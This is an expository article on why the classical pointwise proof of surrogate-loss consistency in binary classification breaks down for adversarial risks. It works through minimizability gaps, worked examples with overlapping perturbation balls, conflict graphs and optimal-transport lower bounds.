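# Why adversarial surrogate risks cannot be analysed point by point

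## The classical argument: minimising the risk one point at a time

Binary classification is the task of learning from labelled examples to sort inputs into two classes. An input x is a list of numbers, for instance the pixel values of an image, and its label y is either +1 or -1. Most learning methods fit a real-valued function f and use its sign as the prediction, which is +1 where f(x) is above zero and -1 where f(x) is zero or below. The obvious measure of success is the 0-1 error, the share of inputs that end up in the wrong class. It is called this because each input counts 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right.

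Minimising that share directly is usually intractable, so algorithms instead minimise a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise. A body of theory from the early 2000s explains when this substitution is safe. The theory depends on being able to split the minimisation of the average loss over all inputs into a separate problem for each input, which only requires choosing one number.

Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, traces the concern about manipulated inputs to 2013 work by Biggio and colleagues and by Szegedy and colleagues, who found that imperceptible changes to an input can make a neural network fail. A popular defence, adversarial training, fits f to the worst version of each input within a small distance ε. The loss at one input then depends on the values of f at all inputs within ε of it, so the risk can no longer be minimised separately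 at each point.

### The 0-1 error and its surrogates

The data follow a probability distribution over input-label pairs. For a region A of the input space, let P₁(A) be the probability that an input lies in A and has label +1, and P₀(A) the probability that it lies in A and has label -1. Their sum P is the distribution of inputs regardless of label. The label probability η(x) is the probability that the label is +1 given input x. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because identical inputs may have different labels, as when two patients have the same test results but only one has the disease.

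In this notation the 0-1 error, or classification risk, is

R(f) = ∫ 1{f ≤ 0} dP₁ + ∫ 1{f > 0} dP₀,

where 1{...} equals 1 where the condition in the braces holds and 0 elsewhere. At an input with η = 0.8, a prediction of +1 is wrong one time in five and a prediction of -1 four times in five. The best rule follows the more likely label everywhere. Statisticians call it the Bayes classifier, and its risk R* is the average of min(η(x), 1-η(x)) over the inputs.

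Nobody knows η in practice, so a learner has to work from a sample, and there the 0-1 error is awkward. It is a step function of f(x), with derivative zero wherever a derivative exists, which leaves gradient descent with no direction to move in. Minimising the number of errors on a sample is typically NP-hard, as Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, points out. A surrogate loss φ avoids the difficulty. It is a continuous, non-increasing function of the margin yf(x), which is positive when f(x) has the same sign as the label, and it tends to zero as the margin grows. The surrogate risk is

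R_φ(f) = ∫ φ(f) dP₁ + ∫ φ(-f) dP₀.

Support vector machines use the hinge loss φ(α) = max(0, 1-α), logistic regression uses φ(α) = ln(1+e^(-α)), and AdaBoost uses the exponential loss φ(α) = e^(-α). All three are convex, so when f is linear in its parameters, the surrogate risk is convex in those parameters and standard optimisation methods can find its minimum. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, also mention a statistical advantage: for some very rich classes of functions, one can bound the risk of the function that minimises a suitable surrogate on the sample, while no such bound is possible for the function that minimises the sample 0-1 error.

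The early explanation for why minimising a surrogate risk should also give a low classification error was that these surrogate losses, suitably scaled, lie above the 0-1 loss, so lowering the surrogate risk lowers an upper bound on the error. Lin (2001), in *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification*, a technical report whose journal version is Lin (2004), did not accept this explanation, because minimising an upper bound is a different problem from minimising the function below it, and these bounds are not very tight. In Lin's view, the error should be compared with the Bayes risk R*, since an error rate of 0.2 may be excellent where the classes overlap heavily and very poor where a line nearly separates them.

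Consistency makes the comparison precise. A minimising sequence for a risk is a sequence of functions f₁, f₂, ... whose risk tends to the lowest possible value, whether or not any function attains it. The loss φ is consistent if, for every data distribution, every minimising sequence of R_φ is also a minimising sequence of R. This is hard to check directly because it involves all distributions and all sequences of functions.

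Calibration is the same requirement at a single input. There the function reduces to one number α, the distribution reduces to one label probability η, and the expected loss is the conditional risk

C_φ(η, α) = ηφ(α) + (1-η)φ(-α),

with lowest value C*_φ(η) over all α. The loss is calibrated if, for every η, driving C_φ(η, α) to its lowest value also drives the 0-1 error at that input to its lowest value. Bartlett and colleagues put it in terms of signs: for every η other than 1/2, the best α of the wrong sign must have a strictly larger conditional risk than the best α overall. A consistent loss is always calibrated, since a distribution may put all its mass on one input. The converse needs an argument, and for ordinary classification there is one.

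Zhang, Lin, and Bartlett and colleagues each supplied a form of this argument, and Steinwart (2007) generalised parts of the theory into a framework for comparing one loss with another. In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) credit Zhang, Steinwart, and Bartlett and colleagues with the theorem that a continuous margin loss is consistent exactly when it is calibrated. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) note that older papers often say "calibration" for what they call consistency, and that papers on adversarial losses use the word for a related but different concept.

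Bartlett and colleagues distinguish three sources of error: the finite sample, the limited class of functions that the learner searches, and the use of φ in place of the 0-1 loss. The classical argument addresses only the third. To exclude the other two, it uses the true distribution and lets f be any measurable function, which in practice means any function whose risk one can define.

### Step 1: separate by input

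The sum of the two class measures is P, and at x a fraction η(x) of the mass belongs to label +1. Both integrals in R_φ can therefore be rewritten over the same distribution and merged:

R_φ(f) = ∫ C_φ(η(x), f(x)) dP(x).

The risk is an average over inputs, and the term for input x depends on f only through the number f(x). The same holds for the 0-1 error, whose conditional version C(η, α) is η when α ≤ 0 and 1-η when α > 0.

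Step 1 is routine in the ordinary setting, but it assumes that the loss depends on f only through f(x). Meunier and colleagues define a loss more generally as a function of x, y and the whole of f, so it may also depend on the values of f at other points.

The step makes the analysis independent of the distribution. *Surrogate Loss Functions*, a chapter in Steinwart and Christmann's textbook on support vector machines, treats the average over labels at a fixed input and the average over inputs as two separate stages. The first stage depends on the distribution only through η(x). One can therefore replace η(x) with a generic number between 0 and 1, solve the problem once for each such number, and use the solutions for any distribution.

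### Step 2: minimise at each input

If each term of an average depends on its own free variable, one can minimise the average by minimising every term. The claim here is that

R*_φ = ∫ C*_φ(η(x)) dP(x),

where R*_φ is the lowest surrogate risk over all measurable functions. In other words, the infimum passes inside the integral.

For any f, the conditional risk at x is at least C*_φ(η(x)), so the surrogate risk, which is its average over x, is at least the right-hand side. To show that the infimum over f is no larger, the textbook chapter picks, for each n, a function fₙ whose conditional risk at every x is within 1/n of C*_φ(η(x)). The surrogate risk of fₙ is then within 1/n of the right-hand side, and letting n grow gives equality. The argument needs care only in making fₙ measurable, since its values are chosen separately at each x. A selection theorem from measure theory guarantees that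 this is possible.

The proof relies on the freedom to choose f(x) at each input independently of its values elsewhere. For example, two inputs might be equally likely, with η = 0.8 at one and η = 0.2 at the other. Under the hinge loss, a free choice of f gives a minimum conditional risk of 0.4 at each input, so the minimum overall risk is also 0.4. If f must be constant, its risk is 1 for every constant between -1 and 1 and larger outside that range, so it cannot attain the average of the pointwise minima. Meunier and colleagues attribute the equivalence of calibration and consistency to the freedom to choose f separately at each input, which the large space of measurable functions provides.

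### Step 3: compare the two losses at each input

We now fix one input and ask how much surrogate loss a wrong prediction must incur. Suppose η > 1/2 and f(x) ≤ 0, so the predicted label is the less likely one. The 0-1 error at this input is then η, when it could have been 1-η. We write θ = 2η-1 for the excess, so η = (1+θ)/2.

On the surrogate side, consider any α ≤ 0. Because φ is non-increasing, φ(α) is at least as large as φ(-α), and so moving weight from φ(-α) to φ(α) cannot lower the sum. Hence

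C_φ(η, α) ≥ C_φ(1/2, α) ≥ C*_φ(1/2).

For a convex loss the final term equals φ(0), since the average of φ(α) and φ(-α) is never below the value of φ at their midpoint. The cheapest way to be wrong is therefore to predict α = 0, at a cost of φ(0), and the excess surrogate loss of a wrong prediction is at least

Ψ(θ) = φ(0) - C*_φ((1+θ)/2).

If the prediction is correct, the excess 0-1 error is zero and Ψ(0) = 0, so the inequality holds trivially. The case η < 1/2 follows by symmetry. So at every input, Ψ of the excess 0-1 error is at most the excess surrogate loss.

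If η = 0.8, then θ = 0.6. For the hinge loss and α between -1 and 1, the conditional risk is 0.8(1-α) + 0.2(1+α) = 1 - 0.6α. It falls to 0.4 at α = 1 and rises after that, so C*_φ(0.8) = 0.4. Since φ(0) = 1, Ψ(0.6) = 1 - 0.4 = 0.6. A wrong prediction has an excess hinge loss of at least 0.6 and an excess 0-1 error of exactly 0.6.

For the logistic loss, the conditional risk reaches its minimum at α = ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.386, where it equals the entropy -0.8 ln 0.8 - 0.2 ln 0.2, about 0.500. Subtracting this from φ(0) = ln 2, about 0.693, gives Ψ(0.6), about 0.193. The same excess error therefore guarantees less than a third as much excess surrogate loss as it does with the hinge loss, although part of that difference is due to scale, since the logistic loss is 0.693 at zero and the hinge loss is 1.

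The table adds two further convex losses from Zhang's and Bartlett and colleagues' examples, with the values worked out for the same label probability.

| Loss | φ(α) | Best α at η = 0.8 | C*_φ(0.8) | φ(0) | Ψ(0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1-α) | 1 | 0.400 | 1 | 0.600 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1-α)² | 0.6 | 0.640 | 1 | 0.360 |
| Exponential | e^(-α) | 0.693 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.200 |
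| Logistic | ln(1+e^(-α)) | 1.386 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.193 |

The logistic minimiser in the third column determines the label probability, because 1/(1+e^(-1.386)) = 0.8. The hinge minimiser does not, because it is 1 at both η = 0.8 and η = 0.6. Zhang considers this a significant drawback of support vector machines, since their outputs don't reliably indicate how confident a prediction should be. It makes no difference if the only goal is to minimise the 0-1 error.

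The derivation used convexity only to get C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), and some non-convex losses satisfy that equation too. One example, from Bartlett and colleagues, is the sigmoid loss 1 - tanh(kα) with k > 0, which has the same Ψ as the hinge loss. Other non-convex losses have C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0), which means that predicting zero is strictly worse than committing to one side when both classes are equally likely (η = 1/2). For these losses Ψ(0) is positive and the formula no longer applies, but Frank gives a simpler bound, in which the excess 0-1 error is at most the excess surrogate risk divided by φ(0) - C*_φ(1/2). Both kinds of loss can be consistent in ordinary classification, but under attack consistency depends on which kind is used.

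### Step 4: average the comparison

Step 3 gives one inequality per input, and what a learner cares about is the average. Here the shape of Ψ matters. For fixed α the conditional risk is a straight line as a function of η. The minimum over many straight lines is a concave function, so C*_φ is concave and Ψ, which subtracts it from a constant, is convex. Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Applied to the excess 0-1 error, it gives

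Ψ(R(f) - R*) ≤ ∫ Ψ(C(η(x), f(x)) - C*(η(x))) dP(x) ≤ R_φ(f) - R*_φ,

where C*(η) = min(η, 1-η). The first inequality is Jensen's and the second is Step 3 at each input. Steps 1 and 2 are also at work here, because they identify the averages of the excess conditional losses with the excess risks. Without Step 2 the right-hand side would measure a distance from the average of the pointwise minima, a number that no function might be able to reach.

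Jensen's inequality can make the bound looser. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, both with η = 0.8, and f takes the best possible value at one and zero at the other. The excess 0-1 error is 0.3. For the hinge loss, the excess surrogate risk is also 0.3, and the bound is exact because Ψ is linear. For the logistic loss, the excess surrogate risk is about 0.096, and the bound guarantees only that the excess 0-1 error is at most about 0.43.

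The curvature of Ψ near zero also determines how fast the guarantee on the 0-1 error improves as the surrogate risk approaches its optimum. A hinge risk within 0.01 of its optimum guarantees a 0-1 error within 0.01 of R*. For the logistic loss, Zhang's bound involves a square root, so the same 0.01 guarantees only an error within about 0.14 of R*. Frank cites a result of Frongillo and Waggoner (2021) that convex losses that are Lipschitz and locally strictly convex cannot do better than a square-root rate in general, although they can when the distribution keeps η away from 1/2.

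No larger function can replace Ψ in the bound. Bartlett and colleagues show that for any θ between 0 and 1, there is a distribution on at most two inputs and a function f whose excess 0-1 error is exactly θ and whose excess surrogate risk is as close to Ψ(θ) as desired. For a convex calibrated loss, one input is enough, because setting η = (1+θ)/2 and f(x) = 0 makes the excess surrogate risk equal to Ψ(θ).

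### Step 5: pass from minimisers to minimising sequences

Consistency is a statement about sequences. Considering only minimisers is not enough, because often none exists. If η = 1, the exponential loss e^(-α) falls as α grows and reaches its infimum only at α = +∞. The sigmoid loss has no finite minimiser at any η except 1/2. Even where exact minimisers exist, a learning procedure is unlikely to find one, according to the textbook chapter.

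Minimisers are much easier to study, however, and in the ordinary setting it is enough to study them. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that three conditions on φ are equivalent:

- φ is consistent;
- at every label probability η, each minimising sequence of C_φ(η, ·) also minimises the conditional 0-1 error;
- every minimiser of R_φ is a minimiser of R, if f may take the values +∞ and -∞.

The third condition implies the second, which is calibration. Suppose the label probability η is greater than 1/2. With -∞ included, the numbers α ≤ 0 form a compact set, so the conditional risk attains its minimum over them. If that minimum equalled C*_φ(η), some minimiser would have the wrong sign, and a distribution concentrated on one input would violate the third condition. The best wrong-signed prediction is therefore strictly worse than the best prediction overall. For a loss with C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), the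 difference in conditional risk is Ψ(2η-1), so Ψ is positive everywhere except at zero.

Along a minimising sequence of R_φ, the right-hand side of the bound from Step 4 tends to zero, so Ψ of the excess 0-1 error also tends to zero. Since Ψ is continuous and vanishes only at zero, the excess 0-1 error itself must tend to zero. For losses with C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0), the linear bound gives the same conclusion directly.

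Both R and R_φ are integrals with respect to P, so changing f on a set of probability zero changes neither of them. A minimiser of the surrogate risk therefore has to be optimal only at almost every input, and it can take any value at the rest. The proofs use this constantly, usually implicitly. Ignoring sets of probability zero is harmless as long as the value of f at each input affects the risk only at that input.

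### Which convex losses are consistent

Calibration leaves one thing to check, whether the best prediction at each η ≠ 1/2 strictly beats zero. Frank states the test for general losses: φ is consistent exactly when C*_φ(η) < φ(0) for every η other than 1/2. Bartlett and colleagues had earlier proved a version for convex losses that one can verify by looking at a graph:

*A convex loss φ is consistent if and only if it is differentiable at zero and φ′(0) < 0.*

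Both directions follow from the slope of the conditional risk at α = 0. If φ is differentiable there, the slope is (2η-1)φ′(0). With φ′(0) < 0 and η > 1/2, this is negative, so a small step to the right lowers the risk below φ(0). For η < 1/2, a small step to the left does the same. If φ has a kink at zero, let its slope be -a just to the left and -b just to the right, where a > b ≥ 0. Moving right from zero then changes the conditional risk at rate -ηb + (1-η)a, which is positive for every η below a/(a+b), a threshold greater than 1/2. For label probabilities slightly above 1/2, moving left or right from zero raises the conditional risk, so the minimiser is zero, a prediction that carries no information about the label.

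Bartlett and colleagues give an example with a = 2 and b = 1, where φ(α) = e^(-2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(-α) for α > 0. At every η between 1/3 and 2/3 the minimiser is α = 0. An input with η = 0.6 therefore receives the value zero and the label -1, which is wrong with probability 0.6, whereas the label +1 would be wrong with probability 0.4. This loss is strictly convex and decreasing, and it lies above the 0-1 loss everywhere, so it has every property that the old upper-bound explanation required. Minimising it can still give the worse label, which supports Lin's objection.

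The hinge, squared hinge, exponential and logistic losses all pass the test. Lin's theorem does not require convexity. If φ(α) < φ(-α) for every positive α and φ has a non-zero derivative at zero, then any global minimiser of the surrogate risk has the same sign as the Bayes classifier almost everywhere. Lin called this property Fisher consistency, after the corresponding notion in parameter estimation, and found that it held for almost all the margin losses then in the literature.

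### The two adversarial risks

In the adversarial setting someone may move each input by at most ε, in some fixed norm, before f classifies it. Frank and Niles-Weed assume that this adversary knows both f and the true label. A single operation describes the worst case. For a function g on the input space, let

S_ε(g)(x) = the supremum of g(x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ - x‖ ≤ ε,

that is, over the closed ball of radius ε around x. Some papers write γ for the radius. The adversarial risk is

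R^ε(f) = ∫ S_ε(1{f ≤ 0}) dP₁ + ∫ S_ε(1{f > 0}) dP₀.

An input with label +1 counts as an error if f is zero or negative anywhere in its ball, even when f is positive at the input itself. An input with label -1 counts as an error if f is positive anywhere in its ball. At ε = 0, the risk reduces to the ordinary classification risk.

The definition above assigns f(x) = 0 to the label -1, as the ordinary risk does. Zhang could call the decision at zero unimportant, but here it needs some care. Meunier and colleagues point out that several papers on adversarial losses counted f(x) = 0 as an error under both labels. They consider this convention unsuited to the study of consistency and a possible source of inaccurate results.

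The adversarial surrogate risk puts φ where the 0-1 loss was:

R^ε_φ(f) = ∫ S_ε(φ(f)) dP₁ + ∫ S_ε(φ(-f)) dP₀.

Because φ is continuous and non-increasing, the first integrand at x is φ of the smallest value that f approaches in the ball, and the second is φ of minus the largest. The loss at a single input can now depend on two different values of f, possibly at two different points. Adversarial training minimises the adversarial surrogate risk, usually by searching for a damaging perturbation of each training example and then adjusting f to lower the loss there. The hope is that a function with nearly the lowest adversarial surrogate risk will also have nearly the lowest adversarial risk. The five steps justify the corresponding hope in the ordinary case.

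## Nearby points with different labels

The adversarial surrogate risk is still an average over inputs. Let m(x) be the infimum of f over the closed ball of radius ε around x, and M(x) its supremum there. The worst losses for the labels +1 and -1 are then φ(m(x)) and φ(-M(x)), and merging the two integrals as in Step 1 gives

R^ε_φ(f) = ∫ [η(x)φ(m(x)) + (1-η(x))φ(-M(x))] dP(x).

The function f usually takes the values m(x) and M(x) at two different points, and neither has to be x. For example, suppose the inputs are points on a line, ε = 0.6 and f(x) = x. An attacker would move an input at 0 to -0.6 if its label is +1, and to 0.6 if its label is -1. The hinge loss is then 1.6 in both cases, compared with 1 without the attack.

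Step 1 is thus still algebraically valid, but it no longer separates the inputs from one another. For this reason, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that the proofs from ordinary classification cannot be used to decide whether a surrogate loss is consistent in the adversarial setting.

### The minimum at a single input

At any one input x, the adversary does not change the lowest conditional risk. Since m(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ M(x), the term for x is at least C_φ(η(x), f(x)) ≥ C*_φ(η(x)). If f equals a constant α on the whole ball, then m(x) = M(x) = α, and the term is exactly C_φ(η(x), α). Choosing α well brings this as close to C*_φ(η(x)) as desired.

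Meunier and colleagues state this as Proposition 2.2 and prove the same for the adversarial 0-1 loss. They concede that it may seem counter-intuitive, because the adversarial risk is usually strictly larger than the ordinary one. The two facts are consistent because the proposition concerns one ball at a time, while the risk depends on how a single function behaves on all of them.

The balls around x and x′ overlap whenever the two inputs are at most 2ε apart, so if f is constant on each ball, it must take the same value on both. For the logistic loss and a label probability strictly between 0 and 1, f must be constant on the ball around x to reach the minimum at x, because any difference between m(x) and M(x) makes one of the two losses larger than necessary. If the inputs fill an interval, the overlapping balls force the same constant throughout, even though the best constant may vary with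 η.

### Example A: two points

Step 2 can fail with only two points. In Example A, half the mass sits at 0 with label +1, the other half sits at 1 with label -1, and ε = 0.6. Without an attack, the lowest error is zero. With the attack, the ball around 0 runs from -0.6 to 0.6 and the ball around 1 runs from 0.4 to 1.6, so they overlap between 0.4 and 0.6.

Let α be the value of f at 0.5. This point lies in both balls, so m(0) ≤ α ≤ M(1), and

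R^ε_φ(f) = ½φ(m(0)) + ½φ(-M(1)) ≥ ½φ(α) + ½φ(-α) = C_φ(1/2, α).

The right-hand side is the conditional risk of an ordinary input whose two labels are equally likely. A constant function makes the two sides equal, so the lowest adversarial surrogate risk is C*_φ(1/2). For a convex loss, this equals φ(0), as in Step 3, so it is 1 for the hinge loss and ln 2, about 0.693, for the logistic loss. For the 0-1 error, the lowest adversarial risk is also that of an input with equally likely labels, 1/2, because a classifier gives only one label at 0.5 and an attacker who moves both points there causes an error on one of them.

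The label probability is 1 at the first point and 0 at the second, so each point on its own allows a perfect prediction, and the pointwise minima are all zero. Step 2 would therefore give an optimum of zero for all three losses, but the true values are 1/2, 1 and ln 2.

This failure begins at ε = 0.5, where the closed balls touch at a single point and the optima jump to the values above. For any smaller ε, the balls are disjoint, so f can be large and positive on one and large and negative on the other, and all three optima are zero. One shared point is enough for the derivation, and a larger overlap does not change the result.

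### The minimizability gap

Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, calls the error in Step 2 the minimizability gap:

gap = (lowest achievable risk) - ∫ C*_φ(η(x)) dP(x).

By Proposition 2.2, the second term can use the ordinary C*_φ even under attack. For the 0-1 loss, C*_φ(η) is min(η, 1-η). Zhong notes that the gap of the adversarial 0-1 loss is in general strictly positive, even over all measurable functions. In Example A the pointwise minima average to zero, so the gap equals the optimal risk.

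In Steinwart's 2007 framework, the gap disappears if the loss is P-minimizable, where P is the data distribution. This means that for every δ > 0, there is a single function whose conditional risk is within δ of the lowest possible value at every input. The functions fₙ in Step 2 of the classical argument have this property. Example A violates the condition for any non-increasing loss with φ(0) > 0. One of α and -α is zero or negative, so at least one of the two points has a loss of at least φ(0). If δ < φ(0), no function has a loss within δ of zero at both points.

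Steinwart proved that a calibrated loss is consistent for every distribution that satisfies P-minimizability. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) explains that this condition is harder to handle for adversarial losses. One has to check it separately for each distribution.

In ordinary classification, a gap can occur only if the learner restricts the choice of f, as with the constant functions in Step 2. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) proves that such a gap is at most the approximation error, the difference between the best risk in the class and the best risk overall. A richer class can therefore remove it. In Example A, f already ranges over all measurable functions, so there is no richer class.

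The gap also undermines the guarantee from Step 4. In Example A, a function that gives a wrong label anywhere in a ball has a hinge loss of at least 1 there, so the comparison in Step 3 still holds at each point, and averaging it gives R^ε(f) ≤ R^ε_φ(f). But the right-hand side is never below 1, so even for an exact minimiser of the surrogate risk, the inequality shows only that the adversarial error is at most 1, which is true of any function. The best possible value is 1/2. The logistic loss also gives only this trivial bound, since its lowest adversarial risk is ln 2, which equals Ψ(1). Some published bounds avoid this problem by including the gap as a separate term.

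The size of the gap depends on the loss as well as the distribution. Suppose the two points of Example A have label probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 instead of 1 and 0. The same derivation applies. The average label probability is 0.7, so the lowest adversarial surrogate risk is C*_φ(0.7).

| Label probabilities at 0 and 1 | Loss | Average of pointwise minima | Lowest adversarial risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
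| 1 and 0 | 0-1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 and 0 | Hinge | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 and 0 | Logistic | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0-1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | Hinge | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | Logistic | 0.587 | 0.611 | 0.024 |

In the second distribution, +1 is the more likely label at both points, so the constant f = 1 is the best hinge prediction at both. The best logistic predictions are ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.386, and ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.405, and no function can take both values at 0.5. The hinge loss avoids the gap here because η cannot be recovered from its minimiser, which Zhang regarded as a drawback of support vector machines.

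The same conflict also arises whenever the inputs fill an interval on which η varies between values strictly inside 0 and 1. The logistic loss then has a positive gap, because its best prediction changes with η while the overlapping balls require a single value. The gap is zero if the two classes are more than 2ε apart, and also if η is the same everywhere, because one constant is then the best prediction in every ball.

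### Example B: how far the dependence reaches

In Example A the two conflicting points are neighbours. Example B shows that the best prediction at x can also depend on the distribution more than 2ε away from x, so even a local version of Steps 1 and 2 would fail. Example B has labels +1, -1 and +1 at the points 0, 1 and 2, with masses 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and again ε = 0.6. The ball around 1 overlaps the other two, but 0 and 2 are more than 2ε = 1.2 apart, so their balls do not overlap.

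A classifier that withstands the attack at 1 must output -1 on the whole interval from 0.4 to 1.6, so it is wrong under attack at both 0 and 2, whose masses total 0.6. A classifier that outputs +1 everywhere is wrong only at 1, so its adversarial risk is 0.4. This is the lowest possible risk, and every classifier that achieves it outputs +1 at 0.5.

Without the point at 2, withstanding the attack at 1 adds only 0.3 to the risk, the mass at 0, while being wrong at 1 still adds 0.4. The best classifier therefore assigns -1 to the whole ball around 1 and is wrong under attack at 0. Removing the point at 2 changes the best label at 0.5 from +1 to -1, even though the two points are 1.5 apart, two and a half times as far as an attack can move an input.

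The surrogate losses show the same dependence. Let a be the value of f at 0.5, b its value at 1.5, and c the larger of the two. Then

R^ε_φ(f) ≥ 0.3φ(a) + 0.3φ(b) + 0.4φ(-c) ≥ 0.6φ(c) + 0.4φ(-c),

and a constant function achieves equality. The lowest adversarial surrogate risk is C*_φ(0.6), which is 0.8 for the hinge loss and about 0.673 for the logistic loss. The best logistic prediction at 0.5 is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.405. Without the point at 2 it is ln(0.3/0.4), about -0.288.

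No fixed distance limits this effect. In one example, 101 points lie at 0, 1, ..., 100 with alternating labels, starting and ending with +1, and each -1 point has 1% more mass than each +1 point. A classifier cannot withstand the attack at two neighbouring points, so it can withstand it at 51 points at most, and the only possible set of 51 is the +1 points. If each +1 point has mass 1, this set has mass 51, while any 50 points have mass at most 50.5, so the best classifier withstands the attack at every +1 point. Without the point at 100, a classifier can withstand the attack at 50 points at most, and the heaviest such set is the 50 points labelled -1. The best answer at 0.5 again changes from +1 to -1, although the missing point is 99.5 away.

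### Conflict graphs

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) turns this kind of counting into a general formula. It calls two inputs adversarially indistinguishable if an attacker can move both to the same place. If their labels differ, any classifier is right on at most one of them under attack. A graph can record all such pairs, with a vertex for each labelled point of positive mass and an edge between any two points that have different labels and intersecting balls. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) calls this a conflict graph.

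The points at which a classifier is wrong under attack must include at least one end of every edge. In graph theory a set with this property is a vertex cover. Conversely, every vertex cover corresponds to a classifier:

1. Take the +1 points outside the cover and answer +1 on all of their balls.
2. Answer -1 everywhere else.

The ball around any -1 point outside the cover meets none of the balls in the first step, since otherwise an edge would join two points outside the cover. The classifier is therefore right at every point outside the cover, even under attack, so the lowest adversarial risk is the mass of the lightest vertex cover. In Example B, the edges join 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, so the point 1 is a cover with mass 0.4, and the points 0 and 2 together are a cover with mass 0.6.

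A calculation from the attacker's side confirms that the lightest cover is optimal. It pairs mass at +1 points with equal mass at -1 points along the edges of the graph. Every classifier gets at least half of the paired mass wrong, so pairing an amount t from each class guarantees an error of at least t. In Example B, the 0.3 at 0 can be paired with 0.3 of the mass at 1, and the remaining 0.1 at 1 with 0.1 of the mass at 2. The total is 0.4, equal to the mass of the lightest cover. The conflict graph of two classes is always bipartite, meaning that its vertices fall into two groups with no edges inside either group, so by the König-Egerváry theorem the largest amount that can be paired always equals the mass of the lightest cover. A pairing also describes an attack, which in Example A moves both masses to one point in the overlap.

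In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues proved a theorem that also covers continuous distributions. It uses optimal transport, which studies how to rearrange one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Here, moving a unit of mass from one class onto the other costs 0 between indistinguishable points and 1 otherwise. If the classes are equally likely, the lowest adversarial risk is (1 - T)/2, where T is the lowest total cost of transporting one class distribution onto the other. In Example A, T = 0, so the lowest adversarial risk is 1/2.

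Bhagoji and colleagues also computed the optimum for real images. They took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7 from each of MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They connected two images from different classes if their Euclidean distance was at most twice the attack radius, and then solved the matching problem. Their adversarially trained neural networks had a higher loss than this optimum, and the difference grew with the radius. Training no longer converged beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. A stronger attack might raise the networks' loss further, so the true difference could be larger than measured.

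These optima are also minimizability gaps. If no image appears under both labels, every label probability in the sample is 0 or 1, so the pointwise minima average zero and the gap of the adversarial 0-1 loss equals its lowest risk. A matching algorithm gives the exact value of this gap for the sample. Zhong describes the gap as an inherent property of the distribution and the class of functions that one cannot hope to estimate, which is a fair warning about the unknown distribution that produced the data. If identical inputs always have the same label under that distribution, the sample's gap is, on average over samples, no higher than the distribution's.

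The 2021 paper applies the same graph to the logistic loss. If a classifier assigns label +1 the probability 1/(1+e^(-f(x))), then its logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label, a quantity known as cross-entropy. For each data point v with mass p_v, let q_v be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the correct label anywhere in the ball around v. Suppose an edge joins u and v. At a place that both balls share, the probabilities of the two labels sum to 1, so

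q_u + q_v ≤ 1.

Bhagoji and colleagues prove that these inequalities and 0 ≤ q_v ≤ 1 are the only restrictions. For any set of numbers q_v that satisfies them, some classifier achieves values at least as large. The lowest adversarial cross-entropy is therefore the minimum of -Σ p_v ln q_v under these constraints, which is a convex problem. In Example A, the solution is q = 1/2 at both points, which again gives ln 2. In Example B, it is 0.6 at the two outer points and 0.4 in the middle, which gives a risk of 0.673.

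The paper's algorithm for larger problems uses the form of the optimal solution, which divides the points into groups and gives every +1 point in a group the same q, equal to the +1 label's share of the group's mass. Example B is one such group. On image data, adversarially trained networks came closer to the optimal cross-entropy than to the optimal 0-1 error. The paper concludes that training on a surrogate explains only part of the gap between the networks' 0-1 error and the optimum.

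### Example C: three classes and randomised classifiers

The classifiers so far assign one definite label to each point. A randomised classifier instead assigns a probability to each label and then draws one. The attacker knows the probabilities but must choose where to move the input before the draw. Randomising can lower the best achievable adversarial 0-1 error when there are three classes, but not when there are two.

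In Example C, three equally likely classes sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1. At ε = 0.55, the balls around any two corners overlap, because the corners are less than 2ε = 1.1 apart. No point lies in all three balls, because the centre of the triangle is 1/√3, about 0.577, from each corner. A deterministic classifier can give only one label at each point in an overlap, so it can withstand the attack at one corner at most, and the best deterministic error is 2/3.

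A randomised classifier can give probability 1/2 to each of the two competing labels in every overlap, and probability 1 to the corner's own label in the rest of each ball. The attacker can then reduce the correct label's probability to 1/2 but no further, so the error is 1/2. No classifier can do better. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the lowest probabilities of the correct label in the three balls. Each pair sums to at most 1, and adding the three inequalities gives q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 3/2, so the average accuracy is at most 1/2.

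Once ε reaches about 0.577, the centre lies in all three balls. The three probabilities there sum to 1, so q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1, and the lowest possible error is 2/3 for both kinds of classifier.

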